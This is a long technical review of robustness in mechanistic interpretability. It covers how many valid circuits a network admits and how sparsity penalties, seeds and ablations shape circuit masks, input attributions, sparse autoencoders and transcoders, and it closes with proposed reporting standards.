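In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors.

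They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. A neuron can often be read in several ways. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If the researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. With a cutoff of 1.5, it is an AND gate. Either reading is valid as long as the later neurons can be read in a way that is consistent with it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

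Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't give a unique answer either. A network could compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "only the first is 1, or only the second". Méloux and colleagues took two XOR algorithms and looked for neurons that carry their intermediate values. They tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of assigning their intermediate values to neurons.

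They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Under this definition, the circuits with only copy A and only copy B in the earlier OR example would count as incompatible, although they describe the same computation. The totals therefore overstate how many different algorithms the network could be running.

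As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, so a stronger size penalty wouldn't have singled one out. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. XOR is also an unusually permissive test, because it has only four distinct inputs apart from added noise. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 error-free circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

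### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They trained one mask on IOI, then a second with an extra penalty on the edges the first had used. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

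Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model contains many distinct mechanisms for IOI, all active in normal operation, but their removal test gives a reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept the model working. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are essential to both, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

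Some shared edges matter. Across 20 runs with the extra penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but a circuit made of those 11 alone was over 90% accurate. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched within them and found a three-edge circuit that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the embedded text to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output.

A circuit this small could plausibly work by counting names. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the logits of the names it attends to. None of the three edges affects where the head attends, so it should attend equally to every token. A name that appears twice would then have its logit lowered twice as much as a name that appears once, which leaves the correct name ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit should fail on prompts that mention both names twice. The published IOI algorithm instead copies the name that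 isn't repeated.

The training loss also affects how many different circuits a search can find, because a less demanding loss rules out fewer of them. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with different seeds. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.34 when they trained the masks to match the model's full output, but only 0.06 when they trained the masks just to predict the right name.

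### Rare words and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. The model sees 16 unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the model's training data, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three per model and condition, each from a fresh sample of words. None of the circuits came from a trained mask, so the results are only indirect evidence about masks.

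Circuits from the same frequency band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The gap was similarly small in the other models, though it was statistically reliable in all five. Most of the difference between two circuits therefore came from sampling different words, regardless of their frequency.

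The circuits behaved much more alike than they looked:

- **New samples.** Tested on words from another sample of the same band, circuits kept 99% to 102% of their original accuracy.
- **Band-specific edges.** Some edges appeared for only one band. When the researchers added these to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as it did on the edges' own band.
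- **Common edges.** In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were about as accurate as the full circuits.

Two results are less clear. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges. They also replaced the model's hidden state at the last word with the state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the answer followed the new state at least 94% of the time, as often as it did within a band. But this worked best near the end of the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the state may already contain the answer. If so, the swap would show that the model stores answers for rare and common words in the same format, but not that it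 computes them in the same way.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions with the same rule. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms, at least in a simple model built to have them.

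The results also depend on what counts as part of a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. For a first-layer head in GPT-2 small, selecting one edge would add 408 others. In the largest Pythia model, the circuit formed by the edges common to all conditions was about 12% accurate when tested alone, but about 97% accurate when its components kept all their outgoing edges. Keeping these extra edges can make two circuits look equally complete when one lacks most of the edges it needs.

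### Alternatives and the model's confidence

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the first step, such as who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

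Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and changing the answer rarely required all twelve neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's raw score was less than 4 points above the intermediate answer's, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

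A simple calculation suggests why confidence would matter. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so suppose that each of the 12 lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons are enough to change the answer, so the 12 can be split into three separate sets that each do so. If the lead is 7.5, eight neurons are needed, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so the number of alternatives can reflect how easy the test is to pass, and is weak evidence by itself of how many mechanisms there are.

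### Why the circuits in Mahale's grid agreed so little

Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable, because their agreement on individual prompts was barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even where the circuits were 95% accurate on average.

For accurate circuits, though, kappa mostly measures whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two circuits are each right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts and kappa is 0. If they make exactly the same mistakes, kappa is 1. Two circuits could contain the same mechanism and still make unrelated mistakes, because each leaves out different minor edges. Circuits in the Pythia study had low kappas too. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for pairs from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27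 for pairs from different bands. (The near-zero figure may partly reflect how the researchers matched up prompts, since each extraction had its own test set.)

Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, one ablation and one threshold per model for their main circuits. Mahale varied all three, along with the metric. Because Mahale's circuits had to meet different requirements, there is less reason to expect them to be equivalent.

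Circuit quality differed as well. Mahale's many ten-edge circuits did little better than guessing, so they aren't evidence against the equivalence view, which is about circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour. Their low accuracy may be partly due to Mahale's gradient-based methods. On the copying task, circuits from one such method, EAP-IG, had 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger Pythia models, while ACDC circuits of the same size had 79% to 99%.

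Both results can therefore hold. Repeated searches with fixed settings may return interchangeable circuits, while searches with different settings return circuits that do different things. Two analysts who use different ablations have to test whether their circuits are interchangeable rather than assume it.

### Tests that tell the cases apart

Analysts can start by running both circuits and the full model on the same prompts. Comparing how strongly each favors the right answer is more informative than counting right answers, especially when mistakes are rare. The most useful prompts are ones where two candidate rules give different answers, like Drori's prompts with two names of the same gender. If both circuits match the model on these prompts, a researcher can claim that they behave alike on that kind of input, but not yet that they work the same way. If only one matches, the other follows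 a rule that the model doesn't use on those prompts.

When two circuits come from different kinds of input, researchers should also test each circuit on the other's inputs. If both perform about as well there as on their own inputs, the differences between their edges are not evidence of different mechanisms. If both fail and are similar in size, researchers can claim that the model relies on different components for the two kinds of input. If only one fails, that may just be because the other circuit is larger.

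A circuit's success on new inputs can also mislead researchers about its mechanism. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to help it name capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by nearly as much on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular city. Before claiming that two kinds of input share a mechanism, researchers should therefore check that the shared components carry information relevant to the answer.

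Researchers can test whether two circuits reach their answers by the same steps by changing signals inside them. Suppose two IOI circuits both seem to contain a signal for which name is repeated. Replacing that signal with its value from a prompt that repeats the other name should reverse the answer in both circuits and in the full model. If it does, a researcher can claim that all three use the signal. If the answer changes in a circuit but not in the full model, the circuit uses its components in a way the model doesn't. Even a perfect result doesn't rule out other algorithms, since two different algorithms passed such tests in one XOR network.

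*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare two models without identifying their algorithms. Sun and Toneva create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of its own model than to those of the other. If neither is consistently closer, the models count as equivalent and the score is near 1. They tested this on small transformers that use known algorithms to check whether a list is a permutation. Sorting and counting algorithms scored 0.01 against each other, while different sorting algorithms scored 0.43. Researchers could try this on two circuits from one model, but they would need to know which components lie outside the circuit, and analysts may disagree about that.

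Unions and intersections give more direct evidence about the edges. If the shared edges perform the task alone, a researcher can claim that the circuits differ only in edges the task doesn't need. If the shared edges fail, the circuits may still describe one mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found in all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, but those found in at least three reached nearly all of it. If the union of two circuits works at least as well as either one, that suggests they are compatible. If it does worse, at least one circuit depended on the absence of edges in the other.

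None of this establishes whether the model has two independent mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues say researchers would have to remove several circuits from the model in a targeted way to determine that. For example, they could remove the edges found only in circuit A, then those found only in circuit B, then both sets together.

| Effect on the full model | What a researcher can claim |
|---|---|
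| Removing either set does little, but removing both ends the behaviour | The model has two routes that can replace each other |
| Removing both sets does little | The model doesn't need the edges on which the circuits differ |
| Removing A's edges ends the behaviour, but removing B's does little | The model relies on edges that B leaves out |
| Removing either set ends the behaviour | Each circuit leaves out something the model relies on |

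Removing any large set of edges can do some damage, so the comparison also needs random sets of the same size from the same layers.

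## Do the same choices affect explanations in terms of inputs and learned features?

Masks can also explain a single decision by the words or pixels behind it, or a behaviour by features that a separate network has learned to extract. Sparsity settings affect both kinds of explanation. For inputs, they mainly control how much of the text or image the explanation highlights. For learned features, one sparsity setting shapes the features and another controls which of them the explanation includes. Changing the selection setting can't repair features that the other setting has distorted.

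### A price on pixels

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest part of an image that they could blur to stop a classifier from recognising the object. Each gate m is 1 where the image stays sharp and 0 where it is fully blurred. The mask minimises

f(m) + λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|³

where f(m) is the probability of the object's class in the blurred image. The first sum measures the blurred area. The second grows when neighbouring gates differ sharply, so it favours smooth regions.

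Fong and Vedaldi added the smoothness penalty because the search tended to find masks that fooled the classifier without hiding the object. One mask had swirls around the rim of a cup. Another had sharp shapes in the sky and left a pole untouched. The penalty weights listed for the pole example are their defaults, so the smoothness penalty may not be enough by itself. The pole mask replaced pixels with a constant colour, which they found more prone to such artifacts than blur.

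The effect of a given λ₁ depends on the resolution of the mask. The default is 0.0001, for a grid of 28 × 28 gates enlarged to cover the image, so blurring the whole image adds 784 × 0.0001, or 0.078, to the loss. With one gate for each of 224 × 224 pixels, the same λ₁ would add 5.0. Since the class probability can fall by at most 1, the best mask at that resolution could blur at most a fifth of the image.

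The mask can instead keep the smallest region that preserves the class probability. If an image contains two dogs, a mask that preserves "dog" needs to keep only one, while a mask that removes "dog" has to blur both. Circuit searches in GPT-2 small showed the same asymmetry, where noising kept one edge of an OR gate and denoising kept all of them.

### Fixing the area in advance

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticised this kind of loss because it adds up a model response, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights on these terms give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the resulting masks.

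The penalty weight λ can be hard to interpret. Suppose the best mask that keeps 5% of an image scores 0.50, the best at 10% scores 0.60 and the best at 20% scores 0.90, and that λ is subtracted from the score for each percentage point kept. The 5% mask then has the highest net score at λ = 0.03, and the 20% mask has the highest at λ = 0.025. No value of λ selects the 10% mask, so a researcher who varied λ would see the highlighted area jump from 5% to 20% of the image.

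Fong and colleagues instead fix the mask's area and search for the highest-scoring mask of that size. To enforce the area, they sort the gate values and penalise the squared distance between the sorted values and a template. For ten gates and an area of 30%, the template is seven zeros followed by three ones. This penalty also has a weight, but they make it as large as they can, so it hardly affects which mask of that size they select. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, also recommends fixing the area to avoid sensitivity to λ.

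They train separate masks for six areas between 5% and 80%, and report the smallest mask that scores at least as high as the whole image. For a picture of a porcupine, about 15% of the image was enough. In other pictures, the 5% mask kept only the most distinctive part, such as an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fretboard, and the 20% mask kept more of the object. Someone who saw only the 5% mask might conclude that the classifier ignores the rest of the elephant.

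Fong and colleagues say their method removes all tunable hyperparameters from the optimisation. But researchers still have to choose the required score, blur strength and mask smoothness, and any of these can change the smallest sufficient area.

### A limit on how far the output may move

De Cao and colleagues set a limit on the mismatch instead of the size. Their method, DiffMask, keeps as few words as possible while the divergence D from the model's original output stays below a chosen margin. The loss is

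(number of words kept) + λ · (D − margin)

Here λ multiplies the mismatch, so a larger λ gives a larger explanation, the reverse of its usual effect. As in Edge Pruning, training adjusts λ. Researchers instead choose the margin, which is easier to interpret than λ because it is an amount of change in the output. The formula has one λ for the whole dataset, so it enforces the margin only on average, not for each sentence.

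Relaxations are rarely compared with the true optimum, but short sentences make the comparison possible. For sentences of up to 25 words, De Cao and colleagues found the smallest sufficient set of words by exact search. They then trained a separate mask for each sentence, once with hard concrete gates and once with REINFORCE, which draws random on/off masks and makes the successful ones more likely. Hard concrete gates found an optimal mask for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE. The two methods kept similar numbers of words, so they must often have kept different ones.

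Finding the optimal mask doesn't guarantee a good explanation. To decide whether a list contains more 8s than 1s, a model has to use every 8 and every 1. De Cao and colleagues measured how far each method's scores for the hidden states diverged from this ground truth. The average divergence was 0.27 for exact search and 0.00 for DiffMask, which predicts the mask from the model's hidden states. Exact search did badly because it optimized the wrong objective, so a better relaxation or a different λ wouldn't have helped.

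DiffMask was also fairly stable on real text. Across five seeds on a sentiment task, the standard deviation of a word's score was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Noise with a price per bit

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, put a mask inside an image classifier and replaced removed content with noise, an approach that IBCircuit later applied to attention heads. If R is an activation and z its gate, the next layer receives

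z · R + (1 − z) · noise

where the noise has the same mean and variance as the activation. The loss is the classification error plus β times an upper estimate of the information that gets through.

The information penalty depends on the activation as well as the gate. For a half-open gate, its formula gives about 0.6 bits when the activation is one standard deviation from its mean and 2.1 bits when it is three standard deviations away. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases. The information penalty therefore penalizes unusual activations more heavily, and these may be the ones that identify an object.

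Schulz and colleagues tested several values of β on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They scaled β by k, the number of activations in the masked layer. If a box around the object contains n pixels, localisation in the table is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the box.

| β | Information per activation | Accuracy with mask | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | – |
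| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.606 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.620 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.574 |

Without a mask, the classifier is 76.0% accurate. Masking can raise its accuracy because each mask is trained on the correct answer and can remove evidence for other classes.

Raising β from 1/k to 10/k removed 60% of the remaining information with little effect on accuracy or localisation, so neither measure is much help in choosing between the two heatmaps. At 100/k, the masked classifier was wrong more often than right, but localisation fell only slightly. A heatmap can evidently point to the object without keeping enough information to recognise it. At 1,000/k, the heatmap was uniform.

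Schulz and colleagues guarantee that a region scored zero isn't necessary for the prediction, but they note that the classifier may still use it when there is no noise. They also warn that the mask may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class, and that heatmaps vary slightly between runs.

### How stable are the highlighted inputs?

The choice of what replaces removed content can matter even when λ stays the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, reran Fong and Vedaldi's method on 1,735 images and changed the blur radius, the number of training steps or the seed. Heatmaps for a standard classifier changed a lot with the blur radius and the number of steps. In one example, a larger radius scattered the highlighted pixels. Heatmaps were much more stable for a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, so their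 sensitivity depends on the model as well as the method. Average accuracy scores did not show this variation across the seven attribution methods they studied.

More recent studies have found similar effects:

- **Expected size.** *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) varies a parameter that sets how sparse the mask should be. Lower values reduced the share of relevant time steps that the masks recovered. For explanations that change the input until the prediction changes, higher values made the new prediction more reliable but altered more of the input.
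- **Strength of the perturbation.** *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains image classifiers to name a set of pixels that fixes their prediction even if an adversary changes the others by up to a set amount. Allowing larger changes generally gave larger and less faithful explanations.
- **Number of random masks.** The method in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) averages over random masks instead of training one. Heatmaps from three seeds became more alike as the number of masks rose. But they still depended on the share of pixels each mask kept, and became noisy when that share was close to 0 or 1.

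Similar-looking explanations can also differ in robustness. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) measures how often a model's prediction stays the same when a few randomly chosen features are added to an explanation. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, highlighted largely the same parts of one image but scored very differently. Overlap between input masks, like overlap between circuits, therefore doesn't show that two explanations are equally robust.

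*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) considers medical image classifiers whose heatmaps shift after fine-tuning while their accuracy stays the same. The shift could come from the model or the attribution method, and the paper argues that results from one method can't support a general claim about stability. Changing λ between the heatmaps made before and after fine-tuning would add a third possible cause.

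### Autoencoders that mix features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a latent, to distinguish it from the features the model uses. Researchers control how many latents are active, either directly or through a sparsity penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show that if this number is set incorrectly, the autoencoder learns latents that don't match the model's features.

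Suppose a model has two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions and equal strength. B occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with A on 10%. An autoencoder has one latent for each feature but can activate only one at a time. If both latents match their features' directions, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever the two occur together, for an average squared error of 0.1. If the B latent tilts 22.5 degrees towards A, it reproduces B alone slightly less well but the combination much better, and the error falls to 0.059. Even a tiny tilt lowers the error, so training moves away from the correct latents.

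A mask over these latents would have the same problem. When A and B occur together, only the tilted latent is active, and it carries half of A's normal strength. A mask for a task that depends only on A might therefore keep a latent that the researcher has labelled B. Changing the mask's λ can't separate A from B, because a mask keeps or removes whole latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how the number of active latents affects what an autoencoder learns, using 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned all the features correctly. With 5, every latent mixed several features. With 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures. Features that tend to occur together were mixed with the same sign, and features that tend to exclude each other were mixed with opposite signs.

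A researcher who relied on reconstruction error would have chosen the wrong autoencoder. With 5 active latents, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the number of active latents is below the true number, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error.

The order of settings during training matters too. An autoencoder that started with 20 active latents and gradually dropped to 11 still learned the correct features. When the number started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong. When a penalty controlled the number of active latents instead, a wide range of penalty strengths gave close to 11, so a well-designed penalty can make the exact setting matter less.

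The true features of a real language model are unknown, which makes the right number of active latents harder to find. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoders with about 200 active latents did best on sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents predict known properties of a text. Many published autoencoders have fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a check that needs no labels, based on how similar the latents' directions are to one another. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the correct number, but in one layer of Gemma it barely changed over a wide range. They also suspect that a setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others, in which case no single number is right.

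### Masks over latents in Gemma 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* combines the two sparsity settings. The researchers placed four autoencoders in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and trained masks over their latents with continuous sparsification. They compared this method with selecting latents by a cutoff on their integrated gradients scores.

The masks were more faithful than integrated gradients for a given number of latents on every task. One mask needed fewer than 20 latents to reach 95% faithfulness. The gap between the methods was small for subject-verb agreement but large for predicting whether looking up a name in a Python dictionary causes an error, where integrated gradients never reached 50% faithfulness.

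The researchers suggest that masks do better because they select latents together instead of scoring each one separately. Masks can also use fewer latents by leaving out duplicates. This may explain a small advantage of integrated gradients, whose circuits sometimes did slightly more damage when removed from the full model, as one would expect if they included the duplicates.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* trained ten masks with different sparsity penalties and found that the latents in smaller circuits almost always appeared in larger ones. It concludes that the method reliably finds core components. But all ten masks selected latents from the same autoencoders. If those latents mix features, the masks can be perfectly consistent and still give a misleading account. A fuller test would also vary the number of active latents in the autoencoders, which would require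 matching latents between autoencoders before measuring overlap.

Circuit size is also harder to interpret for autoencoder latents than for attention heads. Some earlier studies used an extra "error node" to add back to the model whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. A worse autoencoder then gives a smaller circuit, because more of the information passes through that one node. The Gemma researchers left error nodes out, but on IOI a name still needed a latent at each of the four autoencoders to reach the output, even if the layers in between did nothing with it.

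The dictionary circuit passed a more demanding test. It relied on latents that detect any repeated word, which suggested that the full model might mistake a value for a key. The researchers made a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value and then looked up "Ethan" as a key. The correct output was an error message, but the full model gave it a probability of only 8%, compared with 66% for the digit 1. The circuit had therefore helped the researchers find a weakness in the full model, even if its individual latents were flawed.

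### When sparsity hides a step

A transcoder resembles an autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains transcoders to minimize the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' activations. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one, so a single latent can describe several layers that strengthen the same signal.

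This design can also skip steps in the model's computation. In *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second computes their AND. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 input combinations. It reproduced both layers perfectly but had no active latents in the second layer. The transcoder therefore shows the final answer coming straight from the inputs, although cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network.

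Sparsity favours the shortcut in three steps:

1. To follow the real computation on an input where both XORs are true, the transcoder needs three active latents, one for each XOR and one for the AND.
2. A first-layer latent can instead recognise that exact combination of inputs and write both XOR results and the final answer. Only one latent is then active.
3. The penalty applies to active latents, so the shortcut is cheaper even though it needs more latents in total. Latents that stay off add nothing.

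The table compares the real computation, a complete lookup table and the trained transcoder. The figures in the first two rows follow from the network's formulas, assuming the transcoder can output constant values without an active latent.

| Description | Latents in use | Active when both XORs are true | Average active per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, as in the network | 5 | 3 | 1.25 |
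| One latent per relevant input combination | 12 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Trained transcoder | 8 | 1 | About 2 |

A complete lookup table is sparser than the real computation, which supports the argument about incentives. But the trained transcoder had more active latents on average than either the lookup table or the real computation. The experiment therefore shows that a trained transcoder can skip a step, but the number of active latents alone doesn't explain why training produced this solution.

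Some penalties also depend on the length of the vector that a latent writes. Lange and colleagues point out that such penalties barely discourage shortcuts, because they use the combined length across layers. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of 3, while the lengths for nine separate latents, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, add up to 9.

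They found signs of the same effect in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Ordinary transcoders with matched training had similar numbers of active latents in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the ordinary transcoders' contributions were spread evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because it used transcoders from two sources.

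The two types of transcoder also gave conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". The ordinary transcoders had latents for words about selling and latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model uses general grammar as well as some memorisation. The verb latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these verb latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose explanation suggested pure memorisation. They acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be right, since nobody knows the true computation, but the tests on new text favour the grammar explanation.

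A commenter argued that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The network's formulas show why this could work. If a is 3, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the first XOR signal is 3 instead of 1. That alone exceeds the second layer's threshold, so the network outputs "true" although c XOR d is false. There is no reason to expect a lookup table learned from the original 16 inputs to make the same mistake.

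Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be a different penalty that sums the separate lengths for each layer, so the penalty for writing to nine layers is 9 instead of 3. They hadn't tested it, but another commenter had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers.

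## What should a study report so that readers can judge its robustness?

A reader who sees only one circuit can't tell which of its components would change with another seed or penalty. Recent mask studies usually give some evidence on this, but they differ in what they vary and how they describe the results.

| Study | What it varied | What it reported about the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Target sparsity; 12 seeds | Faithfulness at each sparsity; overlap between seeds |
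| Mondorf and colleagues | 5 seeds; two ablations | Overlap |
| *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* | 10 penalties | Whether larger circuits contain smaller ones |
| *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* | Target loss; 256 tuning runs per model and task | Circuit size at each loss |
| *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* | Penalty; 5 seeds | Accuracy at each penalty; heat maps of heads across seeds |
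| Arora and colleagues | 6 to 9 penalty levels; 3 seeds | Nestedness across levels; spread of scores across seeds |
| Zhang | Repeated extractions; image order | Size and overlap |
| Drori | 100 seeds | Behaviour on new kinds of prompt |

None of the eight seems to have crossed penalties, seeds and relaxations in one experiment. Readers therefore can't tell whether a component that disappears at a higher penalty would also have disappeared with a new seed.

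Some summaries also omit which components the runs kept. In the multi-granular study, the heat maps show which heads all five runs kept, so readers can check the claim of consistency. The corresponding figure for neurons gives only the number kept in each layer, and two runs can keep the same number without keeping the same neurons.

A study should report the cutoff it uses to decide which components or edges stay in the circuit, a detail that is easy to overlook. The multi-granular study keeps a component if its hard concrete gate is more likely than not to be non-zero, which with its settings means a score (log α) above about −1.58. A component with a score of −1 therefore stays in the circuit, although the more familiar cutoff of 0.5 would remove it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) instead uses binary search to find the smallest cutoff that removes close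 to 98% of edges, which doesn't guarantee an unbroken path through the circuit.

Researchers sometimes edit the mask by hand. In the weight-sparse study, the researchers removed leftover nodes that had a negligible effect on the loss. For the list-closing circuit, they also removed a few redundant nodes and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that such edits can hide structure. Readers need to see the circuit both before and after the edits. The masks from all 256 tuning runs, which already exist, would also help by showing how often each node survived across settings.

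Testing circuits on held-out data is becoming more common. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier studies tested circuits on the same examples used to find them. In their own IOI experiment, they trained on 200 prompts and tested on 36,084 others. This guards against overfitting to particular names, but it can't detect a wrong rule that fits every template, because the new prompts come from the same templates.

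### Proposed reporting standards

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to repeat the search on resampled data and report the average overlap between the resulting circuits and how much the circuits' error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They also ask researchers to justify their hyperparameters, vary the ablation, and say so if a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

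Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their components. The Edge Pruning circuits from different seeds overlap by 0.5 to 0.7, so they would fall below a threshold of 0.8 even without resampling the data. Since large circuits overlap more by chance, a study should also report the overlap expected by chance.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Its main example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper found that both accounts were partly right, but that the methods behind them made them impossible to compare directly.

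Lan and colleagues' draft reporting standard covers the ablation, thresholds, data and code, in a format that lets an auditor recompute the results. They also offer a checklist for claims about minimal circuits, including random seeds and how the search breaks ties. A language model reads the written explanation and marks each item. In a test on a toy account of IOI, it found evidence for most items but none for repeated initialisations or alternative tie-breaks. This check can find omissions but can't verify that the reported evidence is correct, and Lan and colleagues warn against treating a checklist as proof of quality.

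They also describe an invented audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the study's main plots with new seeds and prompts, but the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several components that had seemed important have no effect or the opposite effect. The repeated runs couldn't reveal this problem because they all used the same measure.

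Lan and colleagues recommend public benchmarks for comparing methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores each method at ten circuit sizes, so the result doesn't depend on one convenient choice of λ. InterpBench provides 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits, so researchers can detect a method that consistently finds the wrong components.

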